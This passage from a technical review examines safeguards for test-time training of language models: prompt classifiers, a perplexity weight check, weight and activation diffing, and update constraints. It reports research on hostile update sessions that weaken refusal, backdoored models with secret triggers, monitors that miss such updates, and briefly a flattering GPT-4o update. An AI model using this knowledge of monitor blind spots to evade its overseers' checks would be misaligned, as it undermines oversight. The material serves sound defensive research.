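Screening results also depend on whether controversial text counts as unsafe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the classifier's developers test a strict mode, which treats such text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts found. The strict mode scored lower than the loose mode on one benchmark (68.9 against 82.8) and higher on another (91.4 against 76.0). Feng and colleagues stopped sessions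 only at the unsafe label, which corresponds to the loose mode.

Young's results also raise doubts about how well the classifier detects unfamiliar attacks. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 new ones, most of which presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. Young suspects that the classifier's training data included some of the public prompts. Feng and colleagues based their sessions on JailbreakBench, one of those public collections. A language model wrote new queries for the sessions, so the classifier can't have memorised the wording, but the harmful goals may have been familiar.

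A classifier has several chances to flag a session that contains several harmful queries. If its errors were independent, a classifier that recognised only a third of openly harmful queries would still catch 87% of sessions containing five of them. It has only one chance if the service trains on a single request and then answers it.

### Why the weight check missed the same sessions

Feng and colleagues applied the perplexity check to Qwen3-8B. They compared the original model with the model at the end of each session, using the threshold of 0.77 that Antonelli and colleagues found for it. The check flagged none of the 100 hostile sessions, 73 of which ended in a harmful answer.

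This can happen because the score is the mean fall in perplexity divided by the standard deviation. Suppose an update makes one of the 100 reference answers much more likely, so that its perplexity falls by 50, and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The mean fall is 0.5, the standard deviation is 5, and the score is 0.1. A fall of 500 would give the same score, because it would multiply both the mean and the standard deviation by ten.

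More generally, if k of the 100 answers fall by the same amount and the rest don't change, the score is

d = √(0.99k / (100 − k))

| Reference answers that become more likely | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.57 |
| 38 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

At least 38 answers have to change before the score passes 0.77. An adapter that affects one subject is unlikely to change that many, because the reference set covers many kinds of harm.

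In the hostile sessions, the average perplexity of the reference answers fell, but too unevenly to produce a high score. A single extreme value can keep the score low. If perplexity falls by 5 for 99 answers and by 500 for one, every answer has become more likely, yet the score is only 0.2. Taking the logarithm of each perplexity first would reduce the influence of such outliers, but it would not help with an update that affects only one subject.

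The check can also flag a small, harmless change, because it measures how consistent a change is across the reference set. If half the answers fall by 1 and the other half by 3, the score is about 2, far above the threshold, even though a fall from 50 to 48 hardly changes the model's output.

Feng and colleagues tried to fix the check by recalibrating it. They ran 400 ordinary sessions with queries from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and chose a new threshold using half of these sessions and half of the hostile ones. They also tried scoring each update separately and taking the highest of the eleven scores.

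| What the check compares | Threshold | Hostile sessions flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of session | 0.77 (original) | 0% | 0% |
| Start and end of session | 0.736 (recalibrated) | 0% | 0% |
| Each update, highest score | 0.77 (original) | 80% | 81% |
| Each update, highest score | 1.363 (at most 2% false alarms in calibration) | 0% | 0% |
| Each update, highest score | 1.162 (at most 5%) | 12% | 2.5% |
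| Each update, highest score | 1.153 (at most 10%) | 12% | 3% |

The rows with new thresholds show results for the half of the sessions that played no part in choosing them.

When Feng and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of ordinary sessions, the procedure chose the same threshold for the comparison of start and end, and the comparison still caught no hostile sessions. More than 10% of the ordinary sessions used for calibration must therefore have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring hostile one. No threshold could catch a hostile session without also flagging more than 10% of those ordinary sessions.

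Scoring each update separately causes many false alarms, because an ordinary session has eleven chances to exceed the threshold. If each update did so independently 14% of the time, 81% of ordinary sessions would raise at least one alarm, which is the rate Feng and colleagues observed. The looser thresholds caught 12% of hostile sessions with few false alarms, so the score contains some information, but far too little to protect a service.

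### Learning by majority vote

TTRL, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, produced a different pattern. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) used TTRL to train five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems. They measured the harmful compliance rate on three collections of harmful prompts, for 15 combinations of model and collection.

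Training on mathematics alone moved the rate by no more than 6 points in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the remaining one, the rate fell from 35% to 5%. Running this kind of update doesn't seem to weaken refusal by itself.

Next, the researchers mixed harmful prompts into the training data and measured compliance with other prompts from the same collection. The compliance rate fell in 13 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training strengthens whatever behaviour dominates at the start. This fits the 12 combinations in which the model at first refused most of the prompts, since the rate did not rise in any of them. It fits the other three less well. One model went from 82% compliance to 94%, but another went from 90% to 88%, and the smallest went from 74% to zero.

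The voting rule helps explain the last case. For harmful prompts, the method took the final token of each response as its "answer". Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of 64 responses comply and 17 refuse. If the 47 are spread evenly over ten endings, each ending gets about five votes, and the refusals' shared ending wins with 17. The training then rewards refusal even though most responses complied.

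Training on the mixed data made the models refuse more, but in every combination it also lowered their accuracy in mathematics by 1.5 to 14 points compared with training on mathematics alone. Some models began to reuse stock phrases regardless of the problem. Antonelli and colleagues' check would not flag this damage, because it responds only when harmful answers become more likely. Their second reference set contains mathematics answers and might reveal the damage if the check's rule used it.

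The most problematic result for prompt screening involved no harmful training text. Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions to the mathematics problems, and the harmful compliance rate rose in all five models by between 2 and 16 percentage points, with the largest increase from 4% to 20%. They suggest that the training rewarded following instructions in general, so the models also followed harmful ones more often. They didn't test this explanation separately, but the result agrees with an earlier finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues that fine-tuning on everyday instructions weakens refusal.

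### A filter on the reward

Khattar and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard meant to let the model learn only from mathematics. If the majority answer to a prompt wasn't a number, the training program gave every response to that prompt a reward of zero.

The filter worked in one of the three reported cases. When the data contained ordinary harmful prompts, it prevented both the change in refusal and the loss of mathematical accuracy in the smallest model. It failed on two models when hostile prompts combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem. The responses still ended in a number, so the harmful part was rewarded along with the rest. Without a filter, these prompts raised one model's harmful compliance rate from about 1% to 45%.

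Although the filter uses text, it is much cruder than the classifiers that providers use. It checks the format of the final answer and ignores the content of the prompt. An input classifier that read the whole prompt would have received the harmful request as input, so the filter's failure isn't evidence against that kind of screening. It does show that a service shouldn't treat a prompt as safe to learn from just because the answer has the expected format.

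### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the experiments are arranged by what the model learned from.

| Training text | Effect of the update on harmful compliance | Harm visible in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples supplied for one answer | very large rise | yes |
| The harmful request itself | small rise, almost none in the larger models | yes |
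| Harmful queries on the topic of the final request | rise of 13 points on average | yes |
| Queries without explicit harmful content | no consistent rise | no |
| Mathematics problems | little change | no |
| Mathematics problems and ordinary instructions | rise of 2 to 16 points | no |

The fourth row comes from two further sets of hostile sessions that Feng and colleagues ran, in which the queries before the final request avoided openly harmful content. The model still fulfilled some of the final requests, but updates did not make this consistently more likely. In one set, turning updates on changed the rate by at most 2.5 points. In the other, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in ten changed by anywhere from −16 to +4 points.

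For short updates, a classifier could recognise most of the text that did the damage. This weakens the premise that a weight change leaves no readable trace, at least for the attacks tested so far. The last row is the exception, because the rise in compliance came from an ordinary instruction that a prompt classifier would not block.

The amount of training probably explains why ordinary instructions did harm in one study and not in the other. Feng and colleagues trained their adapters on at most eleven queries, with one step per query. Khattar and colleagues' runs with added instructions lasted 350 steps, each using many sampled responses to eight prompts. They also used a different training method, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that harmless text poses a greater risk to a service that keeps its updates for a long time than to one that discards them after a conversation.

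The weight check's two results are also consistent with each other, since it caught adapters that made a model more compliant across many subjects and missed adapters that mainly affected the subject of one conversation. Long training on ordinary instructions might well produce the broader change, in which case the check could catch what prompt screening misses, though no one has yet tested this.

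### False alarms in a large service

Even the best result for the weight check would be difficult to use at scale. Suppose a service makes a million updates a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. The check catches all 100 hostile updates and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others:

- correct alarms: 100
- false alarms: 0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 20,000
- share of alarms that are correct: 100 / 20,100 ≈ 0.5%

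If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the service needs more than 200 full-time reviewers, who will find about one hostile update per 200 alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce about 2,000 false alarms and raise the share of correct alarms to almost 5%.

The provider could send a case to a reviewer only when both the prompt classifier and the weight check raise an alarm. If their false alarms were independent, with rates of 0.2% and 2%, only about 40 harmless updates a day would reach a reviewer. But requiring both alarms would have caught none of Feng and colleagues' hostile sessions, because the weight check never raised an alarm. Acting on either alarm would have caught them all, but the provider would also have had to handle the false alarms from both.

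False alarms do less harm if no person has to review them. A service can respond to an alarm by discarding the update and answering with the original weights, so a harmless user loses only the benefit of the adaptation. A false-alarm rate of 2% may then be acceptable, though it would not be if each alarm ended the conversation.

### Attackers who adapt to the safeguards

None of these tests involved an attacker trying to get past the prompt classifier or the weight check. Antonelli and colleagues expect such an attacker to defeat their check, because it depends on the reference set staying secret. They took that set from a public benchmark, so a provider would have to write its own. Feng and colleagues' results are more worrying, because they wrote their hostile queries without regard to the check and it still missed every session.

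Attackers who disguise harmful queries to avoid a prompt classifier may also make them less useful as training data. Young's results suggest that unfamiliar wording can hide a harmful request, but the updates in Feng and colleagues' study had a consistent effect only when the adapter learned from explicitly harmful text. If this pattern holds more widely, prompt screening works better against hostile updates than against hostile prompts in general.

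The evidence for that is still limited. It comes from two kinds of disguised conversation, four fairly small open models and a chat service that the researchers built. They tested only one prompt classifier and applied the weight check to sessions on only one model. An attacker might also select harmless examples that weaken refusal, as He, Xia and Henderson did. That requires access to the model's internal activity or gradients. Users of a closed commercial model can't see these, but anyone can compute them for a service that runs on an open model.

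## Comparing a model before and after an update

The perplexity check measures only whether a model has become more likely to give harmful answers on the subjects in its reference set. *Model diffing* is a wider family of methods for finding what changed between two versions of a model, ideally without having to guess the change beforehand. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that model diffing could have revealed this before release, even if nobody had thought to test for flattery.

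A diffing method can compare the two versions' weights, their internal activity on the same text, or their behaviour, meaning their answers and the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens. Researchers developed most of these methods for ordinary fine-tuning, where a team trains a model once and has time to inspect it. With test-time training, the comparison would have to finish within seconds.

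### Directions in the weight difference

The weight difference ΔW = W′ − W is another large table of numbers, but after a little training it has a simple structure. A layer multiplies its input by W. A gradient step on a single input changes W by

ΔW = s u vᵀ

where v is the direction of the input, u is the direction in which the step pushes the output, and s is the size of the push. A matrix of this form has *rank one*. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that the total change still has rank one after any number of steps, as long as the input to the layer stays the same.

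If v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (0, 1) and s = 2, the first row of ΔW is (0, 0) and the second is (1.2, 1.6). Someone who has only this matrix can recover u, s and v through *singular value decomposition*, a standard calculation that splits any matrix into products of this kind and ranks them by size. Here the second row has length 2, which is s. Dividing the row by 2 gives v, and u must be (0, 1) because only the second output changes.

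The update adds (0, 2) to the output for the input (0.6, 0.8). For (0.8, −0.6), an input at right angles to the first, it adds 1.2 × 0.8 − 1.6 × 0.6 = 0. The update changes the output only for inputs that resemble the one it was computed from, and always along u.

A real update is trained on many tokens and combines many such products. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan choose two matrices whose output goes directly into the activity passed to the next layer, and keep the 20 largest products for each. This gives 40 directions u per layer, the *leading singular vectors*. They run the changed model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activity and each direction. They then flag any later conversation that falls outside the range for any direction.

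In the example, suppose the activity at some token would have been (3, 1) without the update, giving a cosine similarity with u of 0.32. The update adds (0, 2), which changes the activity to (3, 3) and raises the similarity to 0.71. If the similarity never exceeds 0.5 in ordinary conversations, the monitor raises an alarm.

With t directions and n ordinary conversations, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, because the newest conversation has a 1/n chance of being the lowest in a given direction and the same chance of being the highest. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this limit is 4%.

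### How well the monitor worked

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method mainly on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In these models, the trigger stopped the model from refusing requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of answers produced with the trigger. Across all nine, it wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 0.7% of ordinary conversations.

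The exception was a LoRA adapter with several alternative triggers, where the monitor flagged 67% of answers. The proposed explanation is that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. Repeating the training with rarer words raised detection from 27% to 53% before the answer began, but only from 67% to 70% once the answer was complete, so common words can't be the whole explanation. For models trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of the conversations about it.

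An appendix reports a test of whether the monitor needs the original weights. Using singular vectors of the changed weights alone, the monitor flagged every prompt with the trigger for two of five models, but only 6% to 7% for two others. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so it did no better than chance on those two models. With the original weights subtracted, it flagged at least 98.7% of prompts with the trigger for all five models. A provider of test-time training has the original weights, so it can avoid this failure.

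The monitor has a different problem with updates made for a single answer. It detects when a conversation activates something the update taught, which happens rarely in a model with a backdoor. In test-time training, the model usually answers the question it has just trained on, or a very similar one, so its activity should move along the new directions almost every time, whether or not the update is harmful.

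A provider could instead classify the adapter without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics from the singular value decomposition for each of four attention matrices. A simple classifier using these 20 numbers separated harmless from backdoored adapters without error on three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) argues for such checks on the grounds that behavioural tests are slow and expensive, and that models or attackers can game them.

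This kind of check takes the least compute and is the closest in form to what a test-time training service would need. But the classifier has to learn from labelled examples of harmful adapters. A backdoor is added deliberately and takes many training examples, and it may leave a different pattern than a few training steps on one user's question would.

### Turning the difference into words

Statistics can sort adapters into classes but don't describe what an adapter does. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the directions into words. They multiply each direction u by a *lens*, a matrix that approximates the combined effect of all later layers, and then apply the model's output layer. This gives a ranked list of the tokens the direction makes more likely. If fine-tuning has made a model bring up whales, a good method should put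 "whale" near the top.

The researchers compared this method with others on 12 backdoored models, all made from one model with four billion parameters. The best weight method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten words for 11 of the 12. This test can compare methods but is not yet a way to detect backdoors, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real inspector would have to pick it out of many lists.

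They also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. One was refusal words in the lists for a LoRA model trained to comply with harmful requests. Training on similar prompts with proper answers can therefore put refusal words in an update's list, and a provider using test-time training could mistake them for a sign of weakened refusal.

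Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, obtain the description from the changed model itself. Their method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, has three steps:

1. The researchers make thousands of small updates to one model, each with known content.
2. They train a single extra adapter, so that the model with any of these updates and the extra adapter correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"
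3. They add the finished adapter to a model with an unfamiliar update and ask the same question.

The main test used 4,760 rank-one LoRA updates. Each made the model bring up a certain topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the extra adapter on 4,660 of the updates and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 when the researchers asked the question without the adapter. Using the adapter did not require knowing the code. The score was still at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead.

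In a second test, each update came from 100 news stories about one event, and the model had to give the headline. The scores were 4.22 and 4.56 on the same two models.

But an adapter trained to name topics scored only 1.25 and 1.08 on headlines, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 and 1.16 on topics. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets would help. Until then, a provider checking whether an update has weakened refusal would have to train the adapter on updates whose effect on refusal it has already measured.

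The method also failed to recover triggers. When the researchers retrained the adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models. In Feng and colleagues' hostile sessions, the updates had an effect mainly on the subject of one conversation. A method with this weakness might show that a model had become more compliant, but not on which subject.

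### Activity on unrelated text

Comparing internal activity requires running both versions on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use text that has nothing to do with the training. They take 10,000 passages from the web and compute

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the original model's activity in its middle layer at token j and h′ⱼ is the changed model's. They do this for the first five tokens only. Both models read the same passages, so most of what depends on the passage cancels out. What remains is a constant shift that the changed model makes whatever it reads.

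To interpret the shift, they translate it into words, much as the lens does. They also add a multiple of the shift to the model's activity while the model writes, a technique called *steering*. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking will insert recipes into answers about other things.

The researchers tried this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a word-guessing game or a hidden preference from their training data. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers and had to describe the training. When it could also ask both versions five questions, it identified the general aim for 91% of the models. Without the activity differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

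One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, much as the student model described earlier acquired one for owls. The agent found the preference without asking any questions. This is the best argument for checking the model as well as the log, because the comparison revealed a preference that the text did not.

Minder and colleagues believe that the constant shift is a form of *overfitting*, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. If every example is about baking, always leaning towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. They tested this by replacing the part of the updated model's activity along δ with the original model's. The loss on the training data rose in all three models they examined, so the shift had been useful there. On unrelated text, the loss fell in two of the three. In the third,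 similar replacements in other directions also did damage, so that result is weak evidence about the shift itself.

Mixing in other data weakens the trace. Adding 4,000 unrelated web texts to 40,000 training documents about a false fact clearly reduced it, and when 40,000 were added, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In one model, the smallest addition removed the trace but also made the model learn the false fact less well. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models make diffing look easier than it would be on most commercial models.

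### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* gives a more detailed picture of internal activity. It is a dictionary of directions, learned from both models at once, in which a few entries at a time are enough to reconstruct the activity on any token:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ and h′ ≈ Σ fᵢ d′ᵢ

Entry i has the same strength fᵢ in both sums, but its direction is dᵢ for the original model and d′ᵢ for the changed model. If d′ᵢ is long and dᵢ is close to zero, the entry probably represents something that only the changed model has.

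Dictionary training can make two models appear to differ where they don't. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which the true differences were known. One property that researchers had attributed to real model differences appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 factors and disappeared when it had 4,096 entries for 450 factors.

Early crosscoders also struggled with narrow training, which changes only a small part of a model's activity. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adjusted the loss to favour directions that differ between the two models. They report that this method found the directions responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models, including examples of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. It did about as well as methods that don't learn a dictionary.

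A crosscoder works only for the pair of models whose activity it was trained on. If the service updates the model again for the next question, the provider has to train a new crosscoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a variant that starts from a dictionary for the original model and adapts it in stages, which still takes several training runs per update. Crosscoders could help researchers study what a type of update tends to do, but they can't serve as a check on each query.

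### Comparing behaviour

The most direct way to compare the two versions is to give them the same prompts and examine their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the systematic differences. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features and usually produced more general descriptions. However, this approach requires many answers from the updated model, and a small change may not show in any of them.

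Comparing the two models' word probabilities detects smaller changes than comparing their answers. If an update raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 0.5%, the word will still rarely appear, but the increase is easy to measure. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary text and list the tokens whose probabilities rose most at each position. They then count how often each token appears in these lists. A model trained on documents about cakes tends to give "cake" a higher probability even in text about something else.

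This method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' activity differences at every level of mixing, from no unrelated data to twice as much unrelated data as training data. Human teams had taken tens of hours to investigate a model with 52 planted biases, and a single pass of the method found words related to about a third of those biases. Kocher and colleagues can also group words that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both baking and code comments, this gave separate lists for the two topics, plus a list of capitalised fragments from the training documents' headings. This grouping might suit session updates because they combine several queries in one adapter.

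Methods that compare activity or probabilities on ordinary text can detect an update only if it changes them on that text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the revealing words far down the lists that both kinds of method produced, but mostly didn't affect the methods that compare weights. Rearranging the model's internal units had the opposite effect. A user who supplies only text can't do either. But if the provider used such a penalty to keep updates from affecting other subjects, it would also reduce the changes that the activity and probability methods look for.

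### Detecting that a model changed

Customers who use a model through a company's *API*, the interface by which one program calls another, can't inspect its weights or activity. Some of these services do return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect unannounced changes. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this ten times for each version. Their measure is

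S = average over tokens of |ā − ā′|

where ā and ā′ are a token's average log-probabilities in the two sets of replies. The repetition averages out the fluctuations that rounding causes.

Suppose two tokens average −1.2 and −2.5 in the old replies and −1.3 and −2.3 in the new ones. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so their average, S, is 0.15. To find out whether this could be chance, the method repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two random groups and recalculates S each time. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.15 or more, the model has probably changed.

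Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning and had an overall AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two alternatives. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the alternatives. Changes made with LoRA adapters were hard to detect with all three methods, which matters here because test-time training usually uses adapters.

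Even a perfect version of this test would be of little use to a provider of test-time training. Every query changes the model, as the provider already knows, so the test would flag every query. It doesn't show what changed, and S isn't necessarily larger for a harmful update than for a useful one.

The comparison may still be useful after a one-answer update, when the service should have restored the original weights. If S stays high, something from one user's update has carried over to the next user. The provider can check this more simply by comparing the weights, but an outside customer could use log-probabilities.

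### From fine-tuned models to single queries

None of these experiments tested an update made for a single query. The perplexity check appears to be the only before-and-after comparison researchers have tried on test-time training, so the discussion of the other methods below is extrapolation.

Comparing the models is easier when the update is narrow. An update for one question covers a single subject, as did the training of Minder and colleagues' test models, so no unrelated material dilutes the signal. An adapter trained on 250 variants of one puzzle may well overfit as those models did. If the adapter has rank 8, the update to each matrix has at most eight directions to inspect, so keeping only the leading eight loses nothing.

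The small size of a session update is a disadvantage, because Minder and colleagues found that fewer training examples left a weaker trace. Their main experiments on mixing used 40,000 examples. The most encouraging evidence on smaller updates comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who tested some of their models partway through training. After 100 steps on four examples each, well before the backdoor fully worked, their monitor flagged every prompt containing the trigger for two of three types of backdoor, and 71% to 84% of them for the third. So the weights can show what a model is learning before the behaviour is complete. But 400 examples is far more than the eleven queries that a session update is based on at the twelfth turn.

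A more basic problem is that most of these methods identify the subject of the training. This helps an auditor who has a finished model but not its training data, the situation Goel and colleagues and Zhong and Raghunathan had in mind. A provider of test-time training already has the data, so if a user asks how to store bleach, a readout that ranks "bleach" first gives the provider no information beyond what is in the log. The provider needs to know whether the update also weakened the model's refusals, and two updates on the same subject can differ in this.

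A comparison can help when the effect isn't apparent from the text, as with the cat-loving model. Methods that learn from sampled responses or from a teacher's probabilities seem most likely to produce such cases, so inspecting the model's activity would be most worthwhile for them.

It is also hard to know when a method is right. The researchers in these studies mostly planted the change themselves and could check the answer, but nobody knows in advance how an update on an ordinary question will affect refusal. A provider could find out by making trial updates and testing each one on harmful prompts, but small effects take many prompts to measure. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 5% requires nearly 600 prompts for each version, so labelling 1,000 trial updates would take about 600,000 answers. This is expensive, but the provider would only have to do it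 once for each original model, and could use the labels to train a classifier like Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' or an adapter like Goel and colleagues'.

### What each check costs

Suppose a model has eight billion parameters, 32 layers and a rank 8 adapter, and a question and its answer together total 500 tokens. The model needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 8 trillion for the whole exchange. The estimates below are rough and leave out the computation needed for the update itself.

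| Check | Preparation, done once | Work for each update | Cost, in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on adapter statistics | labelled adapters | decomposing the adapter's matrices | less than 0.01 |
| Log-probability test | the original model's values | ten one-token replies | about 0.05 |
| Model describes its own update | an extra adapter, trained on thousands of updates | one question and a short reply | about 0.1 |
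| Weight directions read as words | a lens for the original model | translating about 500 directions | about 0.1 |
| Perplexity check | a secret reference set | reading 4,000 tokens | 8 |
| Activity on unrelated text | the original model's activity | reading 50,000 tokens with half the layers | 50 |
| Monitoring along weight directions | a collection of ordinary conversations | continuing 50,000 conversations by 50 tokens each | more than 5,000 |
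| Crosscoder | none that removes the need for training | a new training run | impractical |

A model writes its answer one token at a time but can read thousands at once, so the perplexity check may take less time than its compute use would suggest. The figure for activity on unrelated text is too low in practice, because a person or a second language model still has to interpret the result. For monitoring along weight directions, a provider might avoid most of the computation by measuring new directions against stored activity from the original model, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this.

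The four checks that need the least compute would fit into the few seconds before an answer. One of them only detects that the model changed, and the other three have produced good results on kinds of training that they or their classifiers were prepared for. The checks that need more compute make sense for updates that remain in use. If an adapter serves 10,000 answers, an inspection that uses as much compute as 50 answers adds 0.5% to the compute spent on answering.

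For one-answer updates, a provider could save or rebuild a random sample and inspect it later. If each inspection took as much compute as 50 answers, inspecting one update in 1,000 would add 5% to the compute used for answering. A service with a million updates a day would then inspect 1,000 of them daily, enough to notice a side effect that occurs in one update out of 100. If only one update in 10,000 were hostile, the provider would sample a hostile one about every ten days, and the user would have received the answer long before the inspection.

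## Limiting what an update can change

Inspecting an update takes time and can still miss a harmful effect. A provider can also apply an *update constraint*, a rule that limits which weights an update changes, in which direction, how far, or for how long. Constraints differ from screening, which checks the text before the model learns from it.

Most update constraints come from research on *continual learning*, in which a model learns one task after another. The usual concern is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task destroys an earlier skill. Such training can also make a chat model lose its tendency to refuse.

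### Which weights

The most common constraint is to train only an adapter. Another is to update only certain layers, as Tandon and colleagues do.

An adapter is easy to remove, but while it is in use it can cancel behavior trained into the original weights. Antonelli and colleagues found that training on supplied harmful examples weakened refusal about as much when it changed only an adapter as when it changed all the weights.

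Limiting an update to a low rank doesn't help much either. The known technique for disabling refusal removes one direction u from the output of a matrix W by adding −uuᵀW, which has rank one. A rank 8 adapter can make eight such changes to every matrix it covers.

### Which direction

*Gradient projection* removes the part of a training step that would change how the model responds to protected examples. In the refusal model with two weights, the weights start at w = (1, 1), and the question about storing bleach produces the gradient (0.73, 0). The provider wants the model to keep refusing a request to hurt someone with a toxic substance, represented as x = (1, 1). The part of the gradient along (1, 1) is (0.365, 0.365). Subtracting it leaves (0.365, −0.365), and a step with a learning rate of 2 gives w = (0.27, 1.73).

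| Request | Refused before | After an ordinary step | After a projected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about storing bleach | 73% | 39% | 57% |
| Request to hurt someone with a toxic substance (protected) | 88% | 63% | 88% |
| Request to hurt someone, no substance named | 73% | 73% | 85% |

The protected refusal rate stays the same, but the model learns only about half as much about bleach. The refusal rate for the unprotected harmful request rises here, but the projection doesn't guarantee that. If the provider protected this request too, the two protected directions would cover both weights, and the model couldn't learn anything.

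*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, applies the idea to language models. The method runs harmful prompts through the original model, finds the directions that the model's internal activity hardly uses, and builds a projection matrix Π from them. It then replaces each update ΔW with ΔWΠ. The method calculates Π once, and applying it adds little computation. The model's outputs on these prompts stay almost the same, because the update acts only on those directions. A harmful prompt unlike the ones used to build Π may use those directions more.

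### Safe LoRA and the dispute about safety directions

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, looked for safety in the weights instead. For each layer, they subtract the weights of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, from those of the finished chat model:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

After training an adapter, Hsu and colleagues compare each layer's update ΔW with its projection ĈΔW. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold τ, they use ĈΔW for that layer instead. The projection keeps only the part of the update that lies along the directions in which alignment changed the model, because the researchers assume that straying from these directions damages safety.

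They also give a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. Computing C takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact Ĉ. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness score was 1.055 with C and 1.18 with Ĉ, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

The formulas can behave very differently. If V is a square matrix of full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged, but C can still shrink it. For example, if V has 0.3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, C turns an update of (1, 1) into about (0.28, 0.03). A much smaller update usually does less damage whatever its direction, so good results with C don't prove that V contains directions specific to safety.

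Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They trained the models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update along the leading directions of V. Keeping these directions made the mathematics training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping random directions did. Any change along the leading directions appears to have a large effect.

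Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, this raised mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and the harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96. With half the directions left in the update, accuracy was 75% whether they chose the directions using V or at random. Harmfulness was 1.60 with V and 1.48 with random directions. They conclude that such a constraint limits the size of a behavioural change but not its kind. They found no individual layer in which safety was separate from general learning, so it is also hard to choose safety layers to freeze.

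This doesn't rule out the method in *Preventing Safety Drift*, which protects whatever directions harmful prompts use, even if useful prompts share them. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems produce overlapping internal activity, so protecting the refusal of harmful prompts would block some useful learning, as in the bleach example.

Other researchers have adjusted the idea. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of an update inside the estimated safety directions and weakens the rest instead of discarding it. It describes these directions as "practical proxies", which is a weaker claim than saying they contain the model's safety. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. It derives the directions from differences between the models' activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and keeps the directions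 fixed during training.

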